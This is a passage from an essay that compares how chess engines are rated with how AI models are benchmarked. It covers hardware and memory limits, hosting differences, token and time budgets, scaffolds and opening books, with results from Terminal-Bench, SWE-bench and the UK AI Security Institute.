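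The engineers then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, using the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks each time. Infrastructure errors fell at every step, from 5.8% of attempts to 0.5%. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring models on leaderboards.

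Raising the resource limit to three times the recommendation cut errors to 2.1%, but the success rate rose by no more than chance could easily explain, because most of the attempts that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Raising the limit further cut errors by only another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would account for less than half of this gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to models being able to use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running demanding tests.

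The line at three times the recommendation is less certain than the overall effect. The success rate seems to have risen by nearly 2 points before that line, and this rise may be real even though it hasn't been shown to be. Where the line falls will also depend on the tasks. On SWE-bench, where models repair existing software, Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

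One task suggests that memory limits could change which model wins. The task is to build a statistical model called a Bayesian network. Some AI models first install a standard collection of data-analysis tools, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of their solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. CCRL's benchmark has the same problem, since equal resources don't help every system equally. But Anthropic rigorously tested only its own models, so the experiment didn't establish how often a ranking would change.

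Anthropic recommended that benchmarks specify both the guarantee and the limit, and set them far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two settings differ only by chance. It also advised readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on such benchmarks until they know that the testers documented and matched the settings.

### Terminal-Bench's response

In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1 after finding eight tasks in which at least one valid approach couldn't reliably finish within the allowed resources. The problem recurred in version 3.0, which had new and harder tasks. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), written by one of the benchmark's reviewers, models were failing some tasks because the allowed resources weren't enough to complete them.

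Version 4.0, from August 2026, therefore raised the limits on processors, memory and time. Following Anthropic's method, the Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected models to need, then chose settings low enough to be practical but high enough not to affect the scores. Every task now has the same eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach.

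This differs from the choice Anthropic illustrated with version 2.0, where it wanted to keep some pressure on resources. Version 4.0 mostly removes that pressure, so a model that wastes memory loses little, and the score comes closer to measuring whether the model can do the task at all.

The limits still affect some models more than others. Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's models, used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. It sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. The team said a setting that allows longer outputs might have helped, but they had not turned it on. Sonnet 5's score may therefore partly reflect how the testers configured it.

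The team called the release 4.0 rather than 3.1 because any change to the resources or the set of tasks requires a new main version number. Models also have to be retested. Scores from versions 3.0 and 4.0 don't belong in the same table, just as CCRL wouldn't mix games at 15 minutes with games at two.

The same team also runs something closer to a TCEC final. In June 2026 Terminal-Bench introduced three very large projects, such as speeding up the compiler for the Rust programming language, with no limits on time, hardware or the number of cooperating models. A winning entry will show that a complete system can do the job, but comparing two entries won't isolate the effect of the models.

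### The same model from different hosts

The tester usually doesn't control the other set of computers, which runs the model. For a closed model such as Claude, the tester sends requests over the internet and doesn't know which chips process them. Anthropic's engineers noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though they never measured this formally.

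With open models, whose files anyone can download, testers can at least compare hosts, the many companies that run the same model and sell access to it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested several popular open models through different hosts on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. It kept everything else the same and averaged four runs. The host affected the score of every model tested.

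Most of the causes Epoch AI identified were faults in the service. Some hosts refused requests because too many arrived at once. Others returned empty or unfinished answers, or cut answers off at a shorter length than they advertised. When Epoch AI reached Amazon's service through an intermediary, OpenRouter, the setting for how hard the model should think was lost, so all three levels gave the same performance. These problems were more common with newer models, which are the ones people most want to compare.

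These results probably overstate the harm to a careful comparison. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times, then counted those that still failed as wrong answers. It normally fixes such errors before publishing benchmark results. Small differences between hosts could also be chance. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings with one model, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and they varied by a similar amount when it changed nothing. But a host that ignores a setting or cuts off answers is running a different test, even if the effect on the score is small.

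AI testers have no check as simple as CCRL's count of positions searched, partly because a model's answers normally vary from one run to the next. The closest equivalent is to check whether a host can reproduce a score the developer has published, but this takes many runs and may fail for reasons unrelated to the host. The developer's own service is usually the best reference, though testers may not want to send it secret questions.

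### When to equalise hardware

Equal hardware makes most sense when both systems can run on the same kind of machine and the question is which program or model is better. This is true of two ordinary chess engines, and of two AI models working in containers. Testers still have to choose how much hardware to allow, because a tight limit favours methods that need less of it. A tight limit is the right test if customers will run the model on small machines. Otherwise, it is better to raise the limit for both models until raising it further changes neither score.

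Systems that need different chips should each get ample hardware, as should any system being tested for its best performance. A tester can check whether the hardware is ample by adding more and seeing whether the results improve. If they do, or if the tester can't afford to find out, it helps to run the comparison at several levels of hardware and publish all the results. Readers can then see whether the winner changes, without having to accept anyone's formula for how much of one chip equals how much of another.

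If the systems run on equal hardware, the tester should state the machine, the resources each system is guaranteed, the maximum it may use, what happens when it exceeds that maximum, and how many attempts failed because of the infrastructure. If each system instead gets ample hardware, the tester should list each side's chips, price and power separately, and make the claim about the system and its hardware together. If another company runs the model, the tester should also name that company, give the dates and settings of the test, and say whether failed requests counted as wrong answers.

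## How much thinking time should each side get?

Chess testers have no single answer, so they publish separate rating lists for fast and slow games. CCRL's main list gives an engine about 15 minutes for 40 moves, while its blitz list gives two minutes for the whole game plus one second a move. De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, noticed that Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3800 on the fast list and 3600 on the slow one, and concluded that at least one of the ratings had to be wrong.

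John Kominek, a hobbyist who has measured engines for years, replied that both can be right, because no games connect the two lists. The differences between engines are also larger on the fast list, because engines with little time make more mistakes that a stronger opponent can exploit.

Computer Chess Index (2026) rates old versions of Stockfish at three time controls. Stockfish 15.1 is 456 Elo ahead of Stockfish 8 when each engine has eight seconds for the game plus 0.08 seconds a move. The lead is 317 Elo with one minute plus 0.6 seconds a move, and 302 Elo with 2 minutes 24 seconds plus 1.12 seconds a move.

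Draws explain much of why the rating gap between engines shrinks with more thinking time. Stockfish's developers note that top engines now draw nearly all their games from balanced openings, especially with more time. In their example, an engine that wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79 is clearly better than its opponent but leads by only about 60 Elo.

More time can also help some engines more than others. When SCCT (2019), another rating site, tested the top engines at several time controls, Stockfish won at all of them. Leela did well in rapid and blitz games but not in the fastest ones.

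### What a doubling of time is worth

A tester can measure how much extra thinking time helps an engine by playing it against a copy of itself that has a longer clock. Rebel's *time odds matches*, published in 2021 on the website of a long-running chess program, reports such matches for 11 engines. The copies averaged one second a move against two, then two against four, and so on up to 16. The table shows how much Elo five of the engines gained from each doubling.

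| Seconds a move | Stockfish 14 | Dragon 2.5 | Stockfish 11 | Wasp 1.02 | Fruit 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 38 | 52 | 88 | 120 | 121 |
| From 2 to 4 | 35 | 43 | 81 | 106 | 114 |
| From 4 to 8 | 15 | 35 | 74 | 89 | 124 |
| From 8 to 16 | 24 | 24 | 54 | 71 | 112 |
| Approximate rating of the engine | 3700 | 3650 | 3500 | 2900 | 2700 |

For most of the engines, each doubling of thinking time gained less than the one before. Stockfish 14's gain rose from 15 to 24, but this is probably chance, since its 16-second copy played only 1,000 games, spread over four opponents. Fruit, a much weaker engine, gained almost as much from the last doubling as from the first. Even at the longest setting, it drew only 44% of its games, compared with 89% for Stockfish 14.

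More recent tests measure how much extra time an old version needs to match a new one. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the project's test results, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to match it in games of ten seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move. In games of a minute plus 0.6 seconds a move, it needs about 16 times as long. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the tests gave Stockfish 14 at most eight times as long, and it still lost by 46 Elo.

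The same tests seem to give the opposite result when the lead is measured in Elo with equal clocks. From one set of ordinary openings, Stockfish 17's lead fell from 108 Elo in the ten-second games to 72 in the one-minute games, even though its advantage measured in time more than doubled. Draws limit how many points a better engine can win, but they don't stop it from doing the same work faster. Someone who looked only at Elo would think the two versions were converging.

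Matches between copies of one engine can also mislead. Kominek had several versions of Stockfish play themselves with increasing allowances, up to 537 million positions a move, and calculated ratings from the results. Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4000, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3600. These ratings put the old versions ahead of the new ones, but Kominek was sure that Stockfish 15.1 would still easily beat Stockfish 10 at that allowance. The newer versions could hold a draw from some of the openings however strong the opponent was, which limited how much rating a copy could gain from more time.

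Rebel's page concludes that Dragon "scales a lot better than Stockfish". That may be true, but Dragon could scale better and still not overtake Stockfish in slower games. A tester can only find out whether it would by playing the two engines against each other at each time control.

### Why Fishtest tests twice

Stockfish's developers test changes in fast games, which take little computing, but most users give the engine far more time. Stockfish's *Contributor Guidelines* therefore require two tests. A change must pass first in games of ten seconds plus 0.1 seconds a move, and then in games of a minute plus 0.6 seconds a move. Each longer game takes about six times as much computing, so it makes sense to weed out bad ideas in the shorter games first.

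The second, longer test is harder to pass. A change that only makes the code faster has an even chance of passing the short test with a speedup of about 0.25%, but needs about 0.7% for the same chance in the long one. A 1% speedup gains 1.4 Elo in longer games, compared with 2.1 in shorter ones, and the long test also requires stronger results.

Some changes help more when the engines have more time to think. One described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-0515* (2026) needed 677,344 games to pass the short test, with a gain of roughly 0.6 Elo. It passed the long test after 46,470 games, with a gain of about 2.5 Elo.

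Other changes fail the short test, so under the normal rules they would never reach the long one. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) describes a change that slowed the engine down. It failed a test at a short time control that required only that it not make the engine weaker, losing by about 0.6 Elo over 376,800 games. The testers then limited both versions by the number of positions searched instead of by time, and the change passed easily. It also passed with a normal clock at a very long time control. The developers couldn't say exactly why it did better with more time, but they kept it.

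A change can also do worse with more thinking time. In November 2024, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20241113-1909* (2024), Stockfish's developers removed a change they had already accepted, because it made the engine weaker at a very long time control. More than 680,000 games at the usual long control had shown a loss of only about a third of an Elo point. Testing at two time controls is much better than testing at one, but it doesn't guarantee that the results will hold at others.

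### A clock for the game or a limit on each move

Testers must also decide whether to set the time per game or per move. With a clock for the whole game, an engine can recapture a piece at once and save its time for a difficult position. A fixed time for every move keeps the engine from managing its time this way, which was Romstad's main complaint about the first AlphaZero match.

Two game clocks can require engines to manage their time differently. Until 2020, CCRL's blitz list gave engines two minutes for every 40 moves, so an engine could use nearly all its time by move 40 and then get another two minutes. With the present clock, it has to save some time for the endgame. According to the rules Ferdy quotes, CCRL at first put games from both clocks into one list and postponed deciding whether to separate them. It now keeps the old games in an archive. CCRL's main list still combines its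 old clock with a newer one of 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move, so CCRL evidently doesn't treat the difference between clocks consistently.

AI testers often set both kinds of limit at once, with a budget for the whole task and a cap on each reply. The cap works like a fixed time per move, and it can hurt one model more than another. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models the same 150 maths questions, with a cap of 2,048 tokens per answer. The cap cut off 49 of the 450 Qwen answers before they reached a conclusion, but only 5 of the 300 DeepSeek answers. A cap of 8,192 tokens cut off none of DeepSeek's. Yang and Hou didn't test the Qwen models on these questions at the higher cap, so we don't know how many of those 49 answers would have been right.

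### What more tokens do for AI models

The most thorough measurement so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, with limits of between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. Many published tests allow far less.

The paper's main experiment used six models: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six used the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. When a model's working text grew too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended if the model kept submitting essentially the same answer.

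Each model made five attempts at every task without feedback, learning only that its answer had been saved. It made another five with feedback, in which it learned whether each answer was right and stopped once it had solved the task. (On the medical benchmark, which gives partial credit, it learned its score.)

The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the larger one, averaging over the models and both kinds of attempt. Where the usual budget is a range, the table shows the top of that range. The last column gives the average gain per doubling of the budget.

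| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain, in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
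| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe the gains on both software benchmarks as small. Terminal-Bench's gain was small mostly because they raised its budget by only 37%. Its gain per doubling is close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. But on HealthBench, 625 times the tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because it comes from 12 tasks and the gains varied a lot between models.

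The other two benchmarks test hacking. The institute had collected their results earlier, under similar rules and always with feedback. One has 71 exercises in which a model must break into a system to find hidden text. All ten models tested on it were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other is a single simulated 32-step attack on a network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. Three of the five models tested were still improving at the limit. The other two had levelled off, the oldest model at a low score and the newest, Mythos Preview, at a high one.

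Newer models usually gained most from the large budgets. On FrontierMath, for example, Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while the later models generally kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks to see why. Newer models could solve more tasks on every benchmark in this analysis, and they solved them more reliably on all but HealthBench. They needed fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six benchmarks. A test with a small budget can therefore miss much of the progress from one generation to the next, just as equal-clock Elo didn't show how much time Stockfish 17 saves.

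The study scored generously, counting an attempt as solved if any of its answers was right, even when the model had no way to identify which one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. The results with feedback are therefore a good guide to tasks where something can check the answer, such as a software test, but a poor one for most expert questions.

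The same rule complicates the finding on whether to use tokens for one long attempt or several short ones. Splitting the largest budget into ten attempts, and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded, raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it added only 3 points, and the three newest models did worse. A chess engine can similarly search for longer or on more processor cores. In an older Stockfish test, searching eight times as long added 218 Elo, while using eight threads added 179. But an engine has to settle on one move, whereas the ten attempts got credit for their best answer.

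McFadyen and colleagues used only one scaffold, and a better one might have raised the scores or changed where they levelled off. They regard their results as a lower bound on what more computation can do.

### Tokens, money, elapsed time or best setting

Suppose a tester wants to give two models the same amount of something. Model A solves 66 of 100 tasks with a million tokens per task, and 70 with four million. Model B solves 46 with half a million, 57 with one million and 74 with four million. Neither improves beyond that. A costs $10 per million tokens and takes 20 minutes to get through them. B costs $2.50 but takes 40 minutes. (All of these numbers are invented.)

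| What each model gets per task | A's score | B's score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 66 | 57 | A |
| $10 | 66 | 74 | B |
| 20 minutes | 66 | 46 | A |
| Its own best setting | 70 | 74 | B |

B wins if each model gets $10, because that buys it four million tokens, but loses if each gets 20 minutes, because it can use only half a million tokens in that time. Even when both models get the same number of tokens, the result depends on that number, and B is ahead at four million.

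Token counts are the easiest of these to reproduce. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) used them because elapsed time depends on the hardware and on how much work runs at once. They work well for comparing two ways of using the same model, but less well for comparing different models, because a token from a large model takes much more computation than one from a small model. Counting positions in chess has the same problem. If AlphaZero and Stockfish had each been allowed the same number of positions, Stockfish would have had about 1/875 of AlphaZero's time.

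Customers mostly care about money, but prices change, and a company can cut its price without changing the model. It is best to publish the token counts as well, so that readers can redo the calculation with current prices. The counts should separate the tokens a model reads from those it writes, since the two usually have different prices.

Elapsed time matters when someone is waiting for the answer, but it depends on how busy the servers are. Also, a model that makes ten attempts at once can finish about as quickly as one that makes a single attempt, while costing ten times as much.

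When the goal is to find out what each model can do at all, each should run at its best setting. Terminal-Bench 4.0 comes close to this with its generous time limit. But the models can then use very different numbers of tokens. Sonnet 5 used 3.3 times as many as Opus 5, so its run would have been cheaper only if its average token cost less than 30% as much. A reader choosing between them needs the token counts beside the scores.

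### One budget or a curve

Using a single budget requires fewer tests, gives everyone one number to remember, and makes results from different testers comparable if they all stick to it. CCRL works this way within each of its lists. Its slow list gives an engine only about seven times as long as its fast one over a 60-move game, so two lists cover that range fairly well. But budgets for AI models differ by factors of hundreds, and a company that can choose a single budget for its announcement can pick the one where its model leads.

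The alternative is a performance curve, which shows the score at every budget up to some limit. DeepMind produced a rough version when it played matches that gave AlphaZero less and less time. McFadyen and colleagues recommend using curves for AI models and comparing old and new models over the same wide range of budgets.

A curve also allows a fair comparison between methods that use different numbers of tokens. Mirzaei tested seven ways of prompting a model, several of which make it criticise or rewrite its own answers. These methods use many more tokens than answering once, and more tokens tend to help anyway. So Mirzaei asked the same model each question repeatedly, took its most common answer, and plotted how accuracy rose with the number of tokens. In none of the 36 comparisons was a method reliably better than this curve at the same number of tokens, and in ten it was reliably worse.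 The questions were all mathematical and the models were small, so larger models may be better at correcting themselves.

Runs at the largest budget also supply most of the curve, so measuring it takes little extra compute. McFadyen and colleagues ran each attempt once, up to the limit, and recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. This also gives the score at every smaller budget, assuming that a model works the same way whatever its budget. But a model told it has only 50,000 tokens may go straight for an answer, just as an engine plays faster when its clock is short, so the low end of the curve could understate what the model can do. A few separate runs at a small budget would show whether it does.

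The expense comes from the large budget itself. At 30 million tokens per attempt, five attempts at each of SWE-Bench Pro's 100 tasks could use up to 15 billion tokens for one model, compared with 8 billion at the usual limit, for a gain of 0.3 points. In practice, few attempts used all their tokens, only 0.3% with feedback and about 8% without it. On Terminal-Bench, where scores were still rising, 13% did with feedback and 34% without it.

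That suggests a way to decide that uses less compute. A tester can start with a moderate budget and count how many attempts run out of tokens. If hardly any do, a larger budget will barely change the score, so a single score is enough. If many do, the tester can continue only those attempts with a larger budget and publish the score at each stage.

A single score is also enough for somebody who already knows what they will spend, such as a customer with a limit of a dollar per task. It isn't enough for a test of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker might have much more to spend than the tester. Readers of launch announcements have different budgets, so I would want the table to show scores for at least a small, a medium and a large budget, with the cost of each.

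## Should each system use its own tools and preparation, or the same ones?

A better opening book can give one engine an advantage even when both have the same hardware and time. Chess testers disagree about whether that advantage should count, so SSDF usually lets engines use their own books and CCRL doesn't.

SSDF's approach suits a buyer, who gets the engine and its book together. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* credits a rating of 3544 to the "strong combo" of the engine Rebel 16.2 and a book by Jeroen Noomen. We can't tell from that number how well Rebel would do with another book. SSDF also doesn't test every engine with its own book. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05*, Wasp played from its own book but Chiron used a free general one. Wasp finished 39 points ahead on the same hardware, and some of that lead may come from the books.

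CCRL's approach suits someone who wants to compare the engines alone, provided the shared book favours neither. Kirill Kryukov explained in the discussion of CCRL's testing conditions that a general book is one nobody has tuned to a particular engine. The group allows several such books because its volunteers prefer different ones.

The choice of book often makes little difference. SCCT gave copies of one engine sixteen different books, and each copy played 300 games. Most scored between 46.7% and 53.5%, and part of that range is probably chance. But one scored 29.3%, a deficit of about 150 Elo. Its book was called NoBookKiller, so its purpose was presumably to beat engines that have no book.

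### Books prepared against rivals

In October 1996 Ed Schröder, who wrote Rebel, accused the makers of a rival program, MChess Pro 5, of winning games with their opening book. *The MCHESS5 computer killer book* (Schröder, 1996) reported matches played the way SSDF plays them. MChess beat Genius 3 by 7½ to 2½, Rebel 6 by 13 to 1 and Hiarcs 3 by 19 to 0, although SSDF rated all four programs within 40 points of one another.

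According to Schröder, MChess's book editor, Sandro Necchi, watched rival programs play, waited for a mistake, and put the winning reply into the book. The rival often repeated the mistake in later games. In one game, Genius castled into an attack on move 11. MChess's book supplied its moves up to about move 19, and when MChess began calculating for itself, it reported a forced checkmate. By Schröder's count, more than 90% of the games against Hiarcs were duplicates.

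Mark Uniacke, the author of Hiarcs, had better evidence that the book was responsible. In SSDF's own games, MChess beat Hiarcs 3 by 16½ to 3½ but lost 13½ to 6½ to Hiarcs 4, which had a larger and more varied book. Judged by those scores alone, Hiarcs 4 would be almost 400 Elo stronger than Hiarcs 3, but SSDF's ratings put it only 12 points ahead.

MChess's author, Marty Hirsch, argued that preparation mattered less than people expected, because an SSDF rating rests on hundreds of games against at least twenty opponents. Schröder thought preparation was worth at least 100 Elo. Göran Grottling, who started the SSDF list, tested the effect by deleting 170 games against four programs that MChess was supposedly prepared for. MChess's rating fell from 2418 to 2386.

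Schröder replied that the traps worked on other programs too, so 32 points was too low. That seems plausible, but Grottling's test at least shows that playing many opponents dilutes the effect. The diluted effect still mattered, because the leading programs were so close together that losing 32 points moved MChess from second place to ninth.

Grottling still thought the opening library "must be one part of this strength". Others in Schröder's discussion went further and said there was nothing to fix. Human players prepare for particular opponents, and a program that keeps falling into the same trap has a real weakness.

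### Book learning and its limits

Chris Whittington, another programmer, proposed that programs learn to avoid openings they had lost with. His program lost to MChess's prepared lines, changed its opening book, and then won five or six games in a row. But SSDF also tested new programs against old ones that couldn't learn, and the old programs would keep losing in the same way.

Learning was also useful outside rating lists. Hyatt (1999) described how people on internet chess servers found a losing line in the book of his program Crafty and played it repeatedly. Crafty played more than 20,000 games a year, and Hyatt had been correcting its book by hand. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Book Learning* explains the automatic method that replaced these manual corrections. After a loss, Crafty stops playing the last book move it used, and sometimes earlier ones. It also marks a line as good or bad based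 on whether its evaluation rises or falls over its first ten moves outside the book.

Hirsch pointed out that if a method only makes unsuccessful moves less likely, it gradually narrows the opening book. This may improve results against one opponent but worsen them against others.

Learning also makes a rating hard to interpret, because the program changes slightly during a match. CCRL therefore switches off all learning and makes any learning files read-only. In the forum thread *How to Test A New Kind of Chess AI?*, one tester doubted that anyone could accurately rate an engine whose learning couldn't be turned off.

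The more lasting solution was to remove the opening books. According to ChessBase, the grandmaster John Nunn chose a set of opening positions for engines to play as game pairs. Hyatt had already warned in 1996 that using a common set of positions wouldn't be neutral either. Genius played some openings very well and others poorly, so it would be at a greater disadvantage than a program with broader skills.

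The world computer championship has mostly let entrants use their opening books. *The future of computer chess tournaments* describes the event's traditional aim as finding the best "chess playing entity", including its hardware and databases. In 2023 the entrants agreed to switch off their books for playoffs only, partly so that nobody could repeat a win from an earlier round.

### How much the scaffold matters

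AI testers have to make a similar choice about scaffolds, often called harnesses. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that changing the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Such large differences are less likely on that benchmark now. In September 2026, the top eight models on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* all scored above 93% with the same simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent.

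The harder Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows a similar spread. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.5's scores on the benchmark's public leaderboard spanned 15 points across four scaffolds, while Gemini 3 Pro's spanned only 4 points, also across four scaffolds. But these data had several scaffolds for each model and only one model for each scaffold, so we can't use them to estimate how much the score would change if the model changed and the scaffold stayed the same.

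In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal scaffold could not retry failed steps or shorten a long history. The improved one could do both, and the full one also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

| Scaffold | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
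|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| Improved | 56.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% |
| Full | 65.5% | 63.5% | 60.5% |

Each model came first in one scaffold. Switching scaffolds changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a scaffold changed the score by at most 5. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the scaffolds caused 7.8 times as much variance as the models.

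I wouldn't put much weight on that ratio. Zhang and colleagues chose three models because they were close together on a leaderboard, and designed three scaffolds to differ. The changes in ranking are also fragile. Kimi's lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved scaffold is one extra success in 200 attempts.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) gives almost the opposite result. With ready-made scaffolds and 642 tasks, the choice of model explained 2.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, and the scaffold explained 0.3%. (The task itself explained 32%.)

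Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the same model in the same scaffold more than once, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. They tested seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent). On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically changed 13% of outcomes, the same share as repeating the run with the same scaffold. Changing the model changed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best.

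Liu and Han also cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Some of the large differences in other studies may therefore come from how well the testers connected the scaffold.

Scaffolds probably matter most when the model is short of a resource, such as working text or steps. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model's working text to 20,480 tokens, which is very little for a software project. A scaffold that shortened old tool results as the space filled up raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. Zhang and colleagues stopped every attempt after 50 steps, whereas one of Liu and Han's models took more than 100 on the hardest tasks. A scaffold that wastes steps does more damage under the tighter limit.

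Scaffolds with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that scores with the same model differed by only 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, but some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others.

### Why a common scaffold isn't neutral

Giving every model the same scaffold, following CCRL's approach, can still favor one model over another, much as a common set of openings could put Genius at a disadvantage.

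The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, ran several models on SWE-Bench Pro using Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model only a command line. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the results with those the models' developers had published.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2, run by CAIS | 50.5% | 56.7% | Claude, by 6.2 points |
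| Developers' published scores | 57.7% | 53.4% | GPT, by 4.3 points |

CAIS also ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, where it scored 54.7%, so the scaffold seems to account for 4.2 of the 7.2 points separating CAIS's first result from OpenAI's. The rest must come from other differences between the tests or from chance. GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, gained far more from Codex, rising from 37.4% to 52.1%.

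Training is one likely reason for such gaps. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on examples from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when the researchers moved them to another. This has no close counterpart in the MChess case, where the programmers wrote the book to fit the opponents.

A mismatch can also come from a small technical detail. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with the model Qwen3.8-27B. OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue when an answer reached the length limit, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, though the improvement could be due to chance. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the other 445.

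The interface that connects the scaffold to the model can matter too. Epoch AI mentions that the Chinese company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service conversations, between two interfaces to one of its models. MiniMax (2025) explains that its model M2 reasons between tool uses and does better if it can see its earlier reasoning. But OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface had no way to send that reasoning back to the model.

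M2 scored 87 on Tau², a version of the test, with its earlier reasoning and 64 without it. On SWE-bench Verified the gap was 2.2 points. MiniMax had a commercial reason to recommend its own service, but any model that works this way has the same problem. A tester who connected every model through the same popular interface to be fair could have badly underestimated M2 on Tau² and hardly at all on SWE-bench Verified.

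### Which model, or which system?

"Which model is stronger?" and "which complete system is stronger?" are separate questions, and CAIS's table shows that they may have different answers.

To find out which model is stronger, a tester should run both models in the same scaffold, then run both in a different one. If one model wins clearly in both scaffolds, its lead is unlikely to come from the scaffold. If the winner changes, neither model is simply stronger, and the tester should report which model does better in each scaffold. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in two scaffolds for this reason.

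To find out which system is stronger, the tester should run each model on the same tasks, in the scaffold its developer offers to customers, and publish each system's cost. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the winner's advantage comes from the model or the scaffold, just as an SSDF reader could enjoy Noomen's opening book without knowing how many rating points it was worth. Zhang and colleagues accept that the scaffold is part of the product and object only when people read a comparison of products as a ranking of models.

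Epoch AI warns that adapting the scaffold to each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. Such a scaffold could improve results on the published tasks without improving them on a customer's tasks, much as MChess beat Hiarcs 3 by a wide margin and then lost to Hiarcs 4. A system test should at least use a scaffold that customers can get.

One experiment can answer both questions if each company's scaffold can run the other company's model. The tester runs all four combinations of model and scaffold, then compares the systems using each model's results in its own company's scaffold, and compares the models twice, once within each scaffold. If a scaffold can't run the other company's model, the tester can compare the models in a common scaffold and the systems in their own companies' scaffolds. This also takes four combinations, but it compares the models in only one scaffold.

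On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, testing four combinations of model and scaffold requires 2,924 attempts, compared with 1,462 for two models in one scaffold. Repeating every run, as Liu and Han recommend, brings the total to 5,848. The tester also has to connect each scaffold properly, check that it passes reasoning and long answers correctly, and keep its version fixed, which is hard because popular scaffolds release more than two new versions a day.

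I think the extra work is worth it when a company announces a new model, because readers of the announcement need different answers. Someone who will use Codex as is needs the system result. A developer who plans to build a scaffold around GPT-5.4 nano needs to know that the model's score fell by almost 15 points outside Codex. If the company can run only one comparison, it should choose the one that matches its claim, and it shouldn't say its model is better when it has tested only its product.

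## How should the starting positions or tasks be chosen?

When engines can't use their own opening books, the tester has to decide where the games start. From the normal starting position, strong engines tend to play the same few games and draw them. TCEC mentions a 100-game test between leading engines in which 88% of the games fell into five of the 500 codes that chess players use to classify openings.

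Varying the openings isn't enough, because strong engines can still draw nearly every game. Jeroen Noomen, who chooses the openings for TCEC's final, followed two matches between Leela and Stockfish. In the first, played without an opening book, all 100 games were draws (Noomen, 2021, *TCEC 21 superfinal opening PGN available*). The second started from roughly balanced openings, and each engine won two games and drew the other 96. With so many draws, an engine could become champion by winning three games and losing two, which is little better than choosing the champion at random.

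### Pairs and unbalanced openings

Testers of strong engines now do three things:

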